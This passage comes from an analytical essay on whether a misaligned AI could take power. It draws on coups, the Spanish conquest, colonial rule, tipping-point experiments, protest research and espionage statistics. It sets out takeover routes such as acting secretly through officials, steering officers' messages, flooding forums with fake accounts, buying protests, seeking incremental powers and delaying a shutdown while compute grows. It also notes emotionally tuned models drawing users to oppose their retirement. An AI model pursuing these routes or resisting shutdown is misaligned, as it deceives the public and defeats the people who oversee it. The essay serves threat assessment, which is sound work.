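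*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt their troops would obey and cancelled an attack on the parliament building. Singh also argues that generals succeed more often than junior officers because their connections help them persuade others that the outcome is already settled.

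This account weakens the hope that an AI could not take over if nearly everyone opposed it. Good Authority's reviewer once predicted that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that an overwhelming majority of its citizens rejected military rule. She later accepted that she had been wrong to rely on public opinion as a guide to support for a coup.

Critics accept much of Singh's theory but think he takes it too far. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, notes that the statistical case rests on only two patterns: coups succeed more often when their leaders have higher rank and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Higher-ranking officers may succeed more often simply because they command more troops. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data begin in 1950, after several important coups in Europe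 and Asia.

Orbach's own cases suggest that beliefs limit what officers find credible. On 20 July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once people learned that Hitler had survived, the claim sounded absurd, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Tokyo in 1936, some senior officers seemed ready to join the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the rebels seized a television station, but the president addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

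An AI that acted openly would face an extreme form of the credibility problem. Few officers would expect their colleagues to support it, so each would probably stay loyal to the government. An AI secretly acting through a defence minister would avoid this problem. An AI that carried an army's messages could also influence what each officer believed about the others, though the Turkish case suggests that it would have to control very many channels.

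### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, had earlier used the sixteenth-century European conquests to argue that a small force can defeat a much larger one without overwhelming superiority. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it first became more powerful than everyone else combined. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. By his estimate, Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, could field.

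Steel, horses and gunpowder helped the Spaniards, but Kokotajlo doubts they explain the outcome. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. The Portuguese had an even smaller technical advantage. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had learned from earlier expeditions, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders. Three such victories within a few decades by men from one small region seem to him too many to be luck.

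Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might be able to take over without miraculous weapons if it were as far ahead of its opponents in cunning as Cortés was of his. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge, using the humans who obey them to suppress those who do not.

Historians dispute the idea that Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with a small force. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* lists the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire as a myth. The archaeologist David Carballo says in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without indigenous allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose state had resisted the empire for decades. They fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then joined them, supplying tens of thousands of experienced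 warriors as well as food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to. Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala after losing two-thirds of his men when he fled Tenochtitlan on 30 June 1520, according to the American Historical Association's *Some interpretive ideas*.

Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers at the final siege of Tenochtitlán in 1521, according to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). About 1,000 Spaniards were present at the end, which implies more than 100,000 attackers in all. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and many were subjects of the empire.

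These allies behaved much like Singh's officers. In late June, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home. In July, the defenders retreated into one district of the city, and the allies returned in large numbers. Cortés's strength therefore depended on whether more than 100,000 people thought he was winning.

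This evidence is consistent with Kokotajlo's account, which gives diplomacy much of the credit. But the example shows only that a few hundred outsiders could start a war and tip its balance when a coalition more than a hundred times their size did most of the fighting. Those allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs before the Spanish arrived. To copy Cortés, an AI would need a similar conflict, perhaps between rival states, and a side that wanted its help badly enough to supply an army.

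The allies also misjudged what they would get. Carballo explains that in Mesoamerica a dominant city usually taxed the people it defeated but left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had reason to expect something similar, but Spain aimed at direct control, and the Tlaxcaltecs spent the rest of the century defending a partial autonomy. An AI's human allies could similarly misjudge what would happen to them once they had won.

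### The dispute over disease

One reader objected to Kokotajlo that disease rather than skill defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other illnesses to which Native Americans had no immunity. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, and the defenders were also starving during the siege of Tenochtitlan. If disease explains the conquests, they are weak evidence of what an AI could do without a plague.

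Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, whose opponents had lived with the same illnesses as the Portuguese. He also argued that disease could not have reduced the indigenous Americans' strength by more than about 90 per cent. If a small force appeared able to defeat a society 10,000 times its size, allowing for disease would lower that ratio to 1,000, which is still remarkable.

The reply assumes that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps about a tenth of its power. One of Kokotajlo's critics thought it would lose much more, because its chain of command would collapse. If its power fell by 99.9 per cent, the conquerors would have beaten an opponent only ten times as strong as themselves. Kokotajlo at one point limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the period.

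Afonso's case doesn't settle the matter either, because he won much less. He took a few fortified ports, such as Goa and Malacca, and left the large inland states mostly untouched. The Portuguese also had better warships. Goa is a closer parallel to Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" than to a world takeover. Portugal held it for about 450 years, so a small power can hold a small, defensible place for that long. Even there the Portuguese relied on local soldiers and traders, and Afonso encouraged his men to marry local women.

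In Peru, Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor, but he arrived at the end of a civil war. According to Restall, as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary, four years of Inca disunity gave the Spaniards enough native allies to survive in the region.

### After the victory

The fall of Tenochtitlan did not give the Spaniards control of Mexico. *The three greatest myths* says that on the day the last emperor surrendered, two indigenous states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were best placed to dominate the region. Spaniards then fought for another 26 years in and around the former empire, with indigenous allies who still outnumbered them. The American Historical Association says that conquering what is now Mexico took the rest of the century.

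A coup is easier in this respect because its leaders take over a working state. Officials go on collecting taxes and running the ports, and often obey the new government because they obeyed the old one. But the plotters still need people to help them govern. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug* describes civilians who organise demonstrations in favour of a coup or take on important governing tasks beside the new junta. Almost none of this is measured when a coup counts as successful once its leaders have held power for seven days. In Dahomey, the ruler whom the paratroopers removed in 1967 had come to power in a coup, and Ruth First counts three coups there in five years.

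A small army can overthrow its own government because the rest of the state keeps working. Foreign conquerors cannot count on this, which is why empires and occupiers depended so much on the people they ruled.

### Who ran the empires

Around 1910, British India and the princely states under its influence had about 300 million inhabitants. The Indian Civil Service, which held most of the senior posts, had roughly 1,200 members, or one for every 250,000 people, and nearly all of them were British. There were also about 75,000 British soldiers, one for every 4,000 people. Indians made up the rest of the state, with about 150,000 in the army, some 200,000 in the police, and several hundred thousand more working as clerks, tax collectors and village officials.

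German-occupied France had a similar arrangement. In mid-1942, Germany had about 3,000 police in the occupied zone, roughly one for every 8,000 residents. France had about 100,000 police of its own across the whole country, and its ministries, courts and railways kept working. Germany also had tens of thousands of soldiers there and could send more.

| Case | Outsiders | Local people who worked or fought for them |
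|---|---|---|
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 Spaniards at the end | More than 99,000 fighters, nearly all indigenous |
| British India, about 1910 | About 1,200 senior officials and 75,000 soldiers | 150,000 soldiers, 200,000 police, several hundred thousand officials |
| Occupied France, 1942 | About 3,000 police and tens of thousands of soldiers | 100,000 police, besides the civil service |

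The Indian and French figures are rounded, and historians' counts vary depending on whom they include. But no plausible correction would give the outsiders enough people to govern alone.

The British historian Ronald Robinson argued that local collaborators helped to create empires, preserve them and eventually dissolve them, as Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues summarise in *Cooperation and Empire*. A handful of European governors could manage large societies in Africa and Asia because local elites found it worthwhile to work with them. When nationalists won over enough of those elites, the governors had to leave.

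The British had little power when they first dealt with Hyderabad, a large state in southern India. According to Bührer, its ruler, the Nizam, saw the first British representatives in the late eighteenth century as possible clients or auxiliaries. They had to follow his court's diplomatic customs, and he would cooperate only if they gave him troops to use against his Indian rivals. A foreign power can thus enter a country by supplying useful services, and AI systems are entering governments in the same way.

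In 1757 the East India Company won the battle of Plassey in Bengal with about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. It won largely because Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the opposing army, had secretly agreed to stand aside. Eight years later the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, but it needed Indian revenue officials to collect them.

Some people served the East India Company while recognizing its faults. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had worked for Bengal's earlier rulers, offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he described how their misgovernment and corruption were draining the province of its wealth.

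Bührer and colleagues think that Robinson concentrated too much on bargains between elites and drew too sharp a line between the colonisers and the colonised. Colonial rule also depended on clerks, interpreters and ordinary soldiers, whose loyalties were often mixed. Colonial governments usually tried force when cooperation failed, and sometimes coerced people into declaring their consent. So the number of local staff shows how much the rulers depended on them, but not how willingly the staff served.

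Rulers who depended on local helpers could sometimes survive losing a large group of them because they had other groups to turn to. In 1857, most of the Indian regiments in the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied or were disarmed by their officers. The British regained control with reinforcements from overseas and with other Indian troops, then raised the proportion of British soldiers in the army.

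### An AI that could do the paperwork

Robinson's theory depends partly on a shortage of administrators, which an AI would not face. Britain could not find, train or pay enough people who spoke India's languages and knew its villages. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be enough to assign one to every inhabitant of British India, so an AI would not need the large numbers of clerks that empires relied on.

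A misaligned AI would still need people to use force for it until it had robots that could. Suppose an occupier employs 400,000 local officials and 100,000 local police, and an AI does all of the officials' work but none of the police's. The occupier then needs 80 per cent fewer local employees, but it still needs 100,000. The people the AI needed most would also be the best able to harm it, because they would have weapons.

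The arrests of Jews in Paris on 16 and 17 July 1942 show the difference between compiling lists and making arrests. The French police had lists of about 27,000 names, taken from their own card index. An AI could have produced those lists in seconds. But about 4,500 French police had to go to people's homes, and they arrested about 13,000 people. Many of the others escaped because someone had warned them. Some of the warnings came from police officers, and machines sent to make the arrests would not have given any.

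Local intermediaries also told their rulers what was happening. Bührer and colleagues describe how colonial states in the late nineteenth century replaced chiefs with bureaucracies and lost touch with their subjects, and how this loss of contact became one of the main causes of decolonisation. An AI with access to phones, bank records and cameras would know far more than a colonial bureaucracy did. People could still mislead it or stop using the devices it monitored, but that is hard to do for long in modern life.

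An AI would be weaker than the conquerors in two other ways. Cortés, the Company and the German occupiers all had a state behind them that could send more men, or seemed able to. Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent a powerful king may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get a hearing at first. A misaligned AI could hardly threaten people with reinforcements unless it already controlled weapons or a government. People might also obey a familiar official who served an occupier but refuse an order they knew came from a machine.

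Secrecy could solve the second problem. The police in Paris knew that Germany had occupied their country, but officials who received an AI's orders through their normal superiors might not know that anything had changed. The AI would, however, have to keep up the deception for as long as it needed them.

If the secret came out, the behaviour of human police would depend on who they thought would win. As a German defeat became more likely in 1943 and 1944, French police became less willing to make arrests, and some joined the resistance. An AI that relied on police would risk the same loss of support each time it seemed to be in trouble.

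## Committed minorities: what small factions achieve in politics

An AI that worked through police and officials who did not know whom they served would be in danger if the truth came out. It would be safer if the public came to accept its power. Few people would argue for that at first, so a small faction would have to win over the rest. Research on committed minorities, small groups that hold their position against the majority, suggests that they can sometimes succeed. But most of this research is about things people care about much less than who governs them.

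### A model in which a tenth of the population converts the rest

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which everyone holds opinion B except for a few committed people, who hold opinion A and never change their minds. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep it and drop any other. If not, the listener adds it and holds both. A speaker who holds both opinions voices either with equal probability.

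Suppose that ten people in a population of 100 are committed to A. One of them talks to Ben, who holds B, so Ben now holds both opinions. The rule gives these probabilities for the next conversation that Ben has:

| Outcome of Ben's next conversation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ben goes back to holding only B | 67% |
| Ben passes A to someone who held only B, and still holds both | 22% |
| Ben drops B and holds only A | 8% |
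| Nothing changes | 3% |

Ben will probably go back to B, because nearly everyone he meets holds it. But he has a fair chance of spreading A before then, even though he is not committed to it. With enough committed people, waverers like Ben become common enough to meet one another, and two waverers who talk are as likely to settle on A as on B.

The tipping point is about 9.8 per cent. Just below it, the population settles with about 65 per cent of people holding only B and about a quarter either wavering or converted to A. Above it, everyone ends up holding A, and quickly, as a million people take only about twice as long to convert as a thousand. Below it, the time to convert everyone grows exponentially with the size of the population, so a large population would in practice never convert.

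The result depends on generous assumptions. Anyone can talk to anyone, although Xie and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulated networks where people had fewer contacts. Nobody prefers B for its own sake or is committed to it. Xie and colleagues say the model suits opinions that people lose little by changing, or change without noticing.

Other models give different thresholds. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that about a tenth as many committed people are enough to overturn a consensus if they are unusually talkative, and that partisan divisions make a consensus harder to overturn. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) found that a committed minority has almost no influence while a consensus is strong, but can bring the whole network over to its view during a crisis.

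Ten per cent of the world's population is 820 million people, 100 times the number of willing helpers in the report's opening example. An AI might make up some of the difference by running accounts that people took for human. These accounts would post often, and the views they expressed would change only if the AI wanted them to.

### Naming faces for money

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (*Science*, 2018). They recruited 194 participants online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Participants did not know how large their group was and could not see what other pairs had chosen.

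Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who used a different name in every round. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the members, and on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. One successful minority had only one more confederate than the minority that failed in the matching group.

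A rough calculation shows why a few extra confederates can matter so much. Suppose a participant remembers her last 12 partners, which is close to the memory length that best fitted the experiment, and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15 per cent of the group are confederates and everyone else uses the old name, the chance that at least seven of the 12 used the new one is about 0.07 per cent. With 25 per cent, it is about 1.4 per cent, roughly 20 times higher. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

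Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and ten groups would be too few to establish one. The participants also had no reason to care which name won. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the results show that a committed minority can change which behaviour people see as acceptable, which is easier than changing what they believe.

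Later experiments have looked at what keeps people from changing their behavior. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes a 12-player game in which eight to ten people played alongside computer players acting as the committed minority. People tended to stick with what they were already doing but also responded to a visible trend. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), acting differently from others cost participants money, and many groups kept a norm after it had become harmful to them.

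### Tipping points among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with copies of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Each population had 24 or 48 copies. Paired copies gained points if they chose the same letter and lost points if they didn't. Once a population had settled on a letter, the researchers added copies that always chose a different one.

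The share of committed copies needed to overturn the convention ranged from about 2 per cent (one copy in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Even when single copies had no initial preference between two letters, populations tended to settle on a particular one, and it took fewer committed copies to move a population towards that letter than away from it. Copies of one model, Llama 3.1, switched to the favoured letter without any committed copies.

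This suggests that the size of the minority matters less than which way the rest already lean. In studies of people, the size needed also appears to vary widely, and Ashery and colleagues cite some in which 0.3 per cent of a population set off large changes in language or behaviour.

The experiment also bears on whether many AI systems might turn against people together. If a company ran thousands of coordinating AI agents, a few compromised ones might change how the others behaved without persuading any person. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this weakness. But agents that readily change which letter they choose might be harder to turn against people.

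### The 3.5 per cent rule

The best-known figure for small groups in politics is 3.5 per cent. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, claimed that no government had withstood a challenge from that share of its population, which in the United States would be about 12 million people.

The figure comes from 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, each sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth measured a campaign's size by the number of people at its largest single event, usually a demonstration, or, for armed campaigns, by the maximum number of fighters. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had helped cause that result. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group, points out that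 Chenoweth deliberately left out reform movements, such as the campaign for women's suffrage.

The 3.5 per cent rule has at least two exceptions. A campaign in Brunei mobilised about 4 per cent of the population and failed in 1962, and one in Bahrain mobilised more than 6 per cent and failed between 2011 and 2014. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a tendency rather than a law, and reports that most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 per cent. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as numbers.

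Mass movements have also become less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) reports that about half of the nonviolent campaigns that ended between 1900 and 2019 succeeded, but fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010 did. Their average peak participation has fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Governments have learned to infiltrate and divide movements.

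The people who protest are a small part of those who agree with them, so the rule does not show that 3.5 per cent of people can impose their will on the rest. The Harvard Kennedy School reports Chenoweth's explanation that when so many people are active, a high proportion of the population is probably sympathetic. The difference can be large, as it was in the American protests against President Trump in March 2026. Salon's *The No Kings movement needs a next step* (2026) reports that more than eight million people took part, or about 2.3 per cent of the population, when only 35 per cent of Americans approved of the president. Fisher's *Protest in Trump's America* (2026) reports that in a survey of over 23,000 Americans that spring, 16 per cent said they had taken part in a protest and another 28 per cent said they wanted to.

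A faction friendly to an AI might fill the streets without this wider support. If an AI paid 12 million Americans 100 dollars each to march, it would spend 1.2 billion dollars and reach 3.5 per cent of the population. But officials would learn little from the crowd about what everyone else thought, so they would have much less reason to change sides. Chenoweth has warned that nobody knows whether the rule holds once people aim for the number.

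Even sincere protests often change few minds. The Spokesman-Review's *The No Kings protests keep growing. Are they having an impact?* cites a study that found most large American demonstrations between 2017 and 2022 had no significant effect on voters' views or political behaviour.

### Small factions that got their way

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut, the US Senate voted on a bill to extend background checks to more gun sales. Polls suggested that about nine in ten Americans favoured checks on all buyers. The National Rifle Association, which claimed about five million members, or 1.6 per cent of the population, opposed the bill. It won by 54 votes to 46 but needed 60 to proceed, so it failed. The association did not have to persuade the public, because most people who favoured the checks did nothing about it, while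 the association's members were known for voting on the issue.

Small factions can also win office. In Israel's election of March 2021, Naftali Bennett's party won 6.2 per cent of the vote and seven of the 120 seats in parliament. Neither of the main blocs had a majority, and Bennett got the post of prime minister in return for his support. Parliament approved his government by 60 votes to 59. But his seven partner parties ranged from the nationalist right to the left and included an Arab Islamist party, so he had to set aside much of what his voters wanted. The coalition collapsed after about a year.

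The Nazi party's rise shows that a crisis can help a faction gain power even when most people reject it. The party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, when about six million Germans were out of work. Nearly two-thirds of voters had chosen other parties, but these were too divided to govern together. In January 1933, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on the advice of conservative politicians who expected to control him.

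None of these factions won over a majority in a free vote. Each got its way through people in a few important positions: 46 senators, the leaders of seven other parties, and a president with his advisers. The rest of the public was inattentive in the American case and divided in the other two. An AI's human allies could do the same only if people in such positions found them useful. An openly pro-AI party would probably scare off potential partners, but one that campaigned for something more popular, such as cheap AI services or military strength, might not.

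### Why a takeover is harder to sell than a name

Suppose that a person gains one point whenever she does the same as someone she meets, and *b* extra points whenever she keeps to the old way, because she prefers it. If a share *q* of the people she meets have switched to the new way, then switching is worth *q* and staying is worth 1 − *q* + *b*. She switches only when:

*q* > (1 + *b*) / 2

In the naming experiment, *b* was zero, so a participant would switch once more than half of her recent partners had. If *b* is 0.6, she switches only once more than 80 per cent have. If *b* is 1 or more, she never switches, even if everyone else does. Centola and colleagues calculated that a modest bias towards the old convention made the necessary minority only slightly larger. But people probably value human control far more than they value a name for a face, so pressure to conform would not be enough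 to change their minds.

The models also leave out opponents who are as stubborn as the minority. Many people would organise against a faction that openly wanted AI to rule. If more than half of a population would never accept AI rule, *q* could never rise above one half, and even people who did not care either way would not switch. Supporters might also keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, friends or freedom. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that people who move early often end up worse off, even when others share their reasons to change.

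Yet stigmatised causes have won. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) cites changing attitudes to same-sex relationships and unmarried couples as examples of a consensus that gave way. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s. However, the change took a generation, and opponents of same-sex marriage could give way without losing any power over their own lives, whereas accepting rule by an AI would mean giving up that power.

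A faction might do better with smaller questions on which most people have no strong views, such as whether an AI may sit on a company's board or hire staff without asking a manager. The value of *b* might be close to zero for each of these questions. Each change might seem harmless, but together they could give an AI much of the control that people would have refused to hand over all at once.

An AI could also concentrate on one community at a time. To make up a quarter of an online forum with 1,000 members, it would need to add about 334 accounts. Centola and colleagues mention a similar practice in China, where the government has reportedly used small groups who hide their identities to steer discussion on social media. If the accounts were convincing, the AI would need no human supporters in the forum. But members could compare what they read there with what they heard elsewhere, and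 the forum could not protect the AI from a government.

### Buying time

A faction that could never win a majority might still delay a response to a misaligned AI until the AI is hard to stop. The AIs in Karnofsky's essay need protection only until their headquarters is strong enough to make governments hesitate to attack it. Suppose a government wants to close a data centre because it suspects that the AI there is misaligned. The owners go to court, local workers protest about their jobs, customers complain, and some people argue that the AI has rights. Together they delay the closure by six months. If the AI doubles its computing power every two months, it will have eight times as much by then.

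The people in this example do not want an AI to take over, and their demands would be reasonable in most other cases. Because they do not know they are helping, the stigma of supporting a takeover would not deter them. They also do not have to agree with one another.

A harmless version of this has already happened. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, protests led the company to restore it for paying customers within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had little reason to refuse, because it did not regard the model as a danger to humanity. Delaying the shutdown of a system that had killed people or openly defied its owners would be much harder. Such protests would work best early, while experts still disagreed about the evidence.

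Public support also matters less where a few people can act alone. It may take sixty senators to pass a law, but the head of an AI company can order a shutdown without asking anyone. A campaign could delay the shutdown only if the executive feared how customers, investors or staff would react.

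## How many people would side with an AI

Some engineers and executives could help an AI without persuading anyone else. Nobody knows how many of them would be willing, because nobody has yet faced the choice. The closest evidence comes from people who betrayed their own countries and from surveys about AI, but neither fits this case well.

### Spies with security clearances

Governments investigate people before giving them security clearances, so the share of cleared people who go on to spy gives a rough rate of betrayal among trusted insiders. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The cases come from a database at PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Department of Defense, and include some people who leaked secrets to the press or broke export laws, and some who were never convicted.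 When they began, 138 of the 209 held a clearance and 62 did not, while the status of the other nine is unknown.

In 2015 about 4.25 million people had clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. New spies averaged two a year, or about one for every 2.1 million cleared people. At that rate, a person who held a clearance for 20 years had about a one in 105,000 chance of becoming a known spy. Dividing the total number of spies by the number of cleared people gives one in 31,000, but that compares 69 years of spies with a single year's staff.

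The size of the cleared workforce is uncertain too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* counts 4.9 million people that year and reports that there may have been more at times during the Cold War. A larger workforce would lower the rate. But ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, shows that only 2.9 million of 4.2 million cleared people had access to secrets. Counting only those people would raise the rate by about 44 per cent. The rate also varies over time. In the 1980s, 50 people with clearances began to spy, or five a year. At that pace, the 20-year figure would be about one in 42,000.

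All these figures leave out undetected spies. Wilder (2017) points out in *The Psychology of Espionage*, an article in the CIA's journal, that researchers can study only spies who were caught. Many of those spies had been certain they would not be. The CIA officer Harold Nicholson started spying after the arrest of his colleague Aldrich Ames, intending to do better. A State Department analyst and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years before the FBI arrested them. If nine out of ten spies were never found, the rate would be about one in 10,500, but nobody knows what proportion go undetected.

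Spies' motives are also only a partial guide to what people might do for an AI. Money was the sole or main motive of 37 per cent of Herbig's spies who began after 1989, and an AI could presumably offer money. Another 35 per cent acted mainly from divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause. Many of them had family or political ties to the other country, and few people have comparable ties to an AI. Coercion was the main motive of only five of the 209 spies, and all five began before 1980.

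Most recent spies volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. People willing to help an AI in hiding would not know how to contact it, so it would have to find them, and each approach would risk exposing it.

### Collaborators in occupied countries

Spying for a foreign state is rare partly because the spy's own state is still in charge. The German occupations of the Second World War show how many people helped once a hostile power had taken control. Norway then had about three million inhabitants and the Netherlands about nine million. The table's figures are rounded, and the shares are of the whole population, including children.

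| Definition of a collaborator | Norway | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered to fight for Germany | About 5,000 (0.2%) | Over 20,000 (0.2 to 0.3%) |
| Belonged to the national Nazi party at its peak | About 43,000 (1.4%) | About 100,000 (1.1%) |
| Had a case file with the post-war authorities | About 90,000 (3%) | About 425,000 (5%) |

The broadest definition gives a share about 15 to 20 times as large as the narrowest. The case files include people whose neighbours had falsely accused them, and only about a fifth of the Dutch suspects appeared before a court. Party membership includes people who only paid their dues. But none of these definitions covers most of the officials and police who simply stayed in their jobs.

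Historians of both countries describe mixed motives. Some collaborators believed in Nazism or hated communism, and others wanted a job, a promotion or an adventure, or followed relatives who had already joined. Many Norwegian volunteers expected to help defend Finland against the Soviet Union, but the Germans sent them to the front near Leningrad. The Norwegian party had a few thousand active members before the invasion and grew to more than 40,000 after the Germans put its leader, Vidkun Quisling, in office, so many people evidently joined because it was in power.

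A misaligned AI could therefore expect more open support after a takeover than before one. One or two per cent is a reasonable guess for a regime that seems secure, but it's probably much too high for an AI whose plot could still fail. The German occupiers also had the advantages of being human and of holding some ideas that already had local followers. An AI would lack these advantages, though it might treat people better.

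### What people say about AI

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed Americans about AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. In the 2023 survey, nearly 40 per cent thought sentient AI (AI that can have feelings) was possible, and fewer than a quarter thought it impossible. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which cites these figures, adds that 19 per cent believed some existing AIs were sentient. People broadly agreed that sentient AIs would deserve some moral consideration, though less than humans.

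That sympathy has limits. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that Americans saw more signs of a mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but also that support for banning sentience-related technologies rose. So people can believe that a machine has feelings and still conclude that nobody should build it. None of these questions measured whether respondents would help an AI against other people, and someone who thinks AIs deserve kind treatment may entirely oppose being ruled by them.

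Opinions on the subject may also be easy to change. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes an experiment in which information about how the law treats other non-human entities, such as corporations, persuaded 16.6 per cent of those who had opposed legal personhood for AIs. But the paper warns that an earlier Sentience Institute survey, on factory farming, failed to replicate.

A few writers go much further and welcome AI as humanity's successor. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued in talks that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. These writers generally imagine a peaceful handover to an AI that deserves it. They might be appalled by one that lied and killed to gain power,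 but an AI seeking their help would not describe itself that way.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o is better evidence of attachment to a particular system, because people acted on their feelings. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a smaller version of GPT-4o to sort them. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 29 per cent mentioned users' rights, and 28 per cent mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. Activity peaked when OpenAI finally removed the model.

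*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent said that the user's work depended on it. Lai warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. However, most of the users were customers complaining to a company, and they did not think they were choosing an AI over humanity.

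### From an answer to an act

Surveys are particularly bad at measuring rare attitudes. If one person in 1,000 would help an AI, and one in 100 of the others said they would by mistake or as a joke, the survey would report about 1.1 per cent, and ten out of every 11 of those answers would be false. The Pew Research Center once found that 12 per cent of people under 30 in an online opt-in survey claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

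Even sincere supporters often do very little. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that might be 800,000 people. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be fewer than one in 100 of them, even though posting a complaint takes almost no effort. Wu counted only original posts with one hashtag on one site, so the true share of protesters was higher, but few people who like a product will take risks for it.

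People may also do things they were sure they would never do. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Psychiatrists he consulted expected about one volunteer in 1,000 to continue to the highest voltage. In his best-known version, 26 of 40 did. Some volunteers probably suspected the shocks were fake, so the result may exaggerate how obedient they were. Still, the psychiatrists' forecast, which was the same as the illustrative rate of willingness in the report's opening example, was too low by a factor of 650.

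Milgram's volunteers followed instructions one step at a time from someone who seemed to have the authority to give them, even though they did not want to hurt anyone. We would learn very little about how people would behave in that situation from a survey that asked "Would you help an AI take over?"

### Why disapproval deters, and when it does not

If nearly everyone regarded helping an AI as treason against humanity, a willing person would have to reckon with their disapproval as well as her own conscience. Suppose that helping is worth *b* points to her, that her own conscience costs her *c* points, that other people's disapproval would cost *s* points, and that the chance of their finding out is *q*. She helps only when:

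*b* > *c* + *qs*

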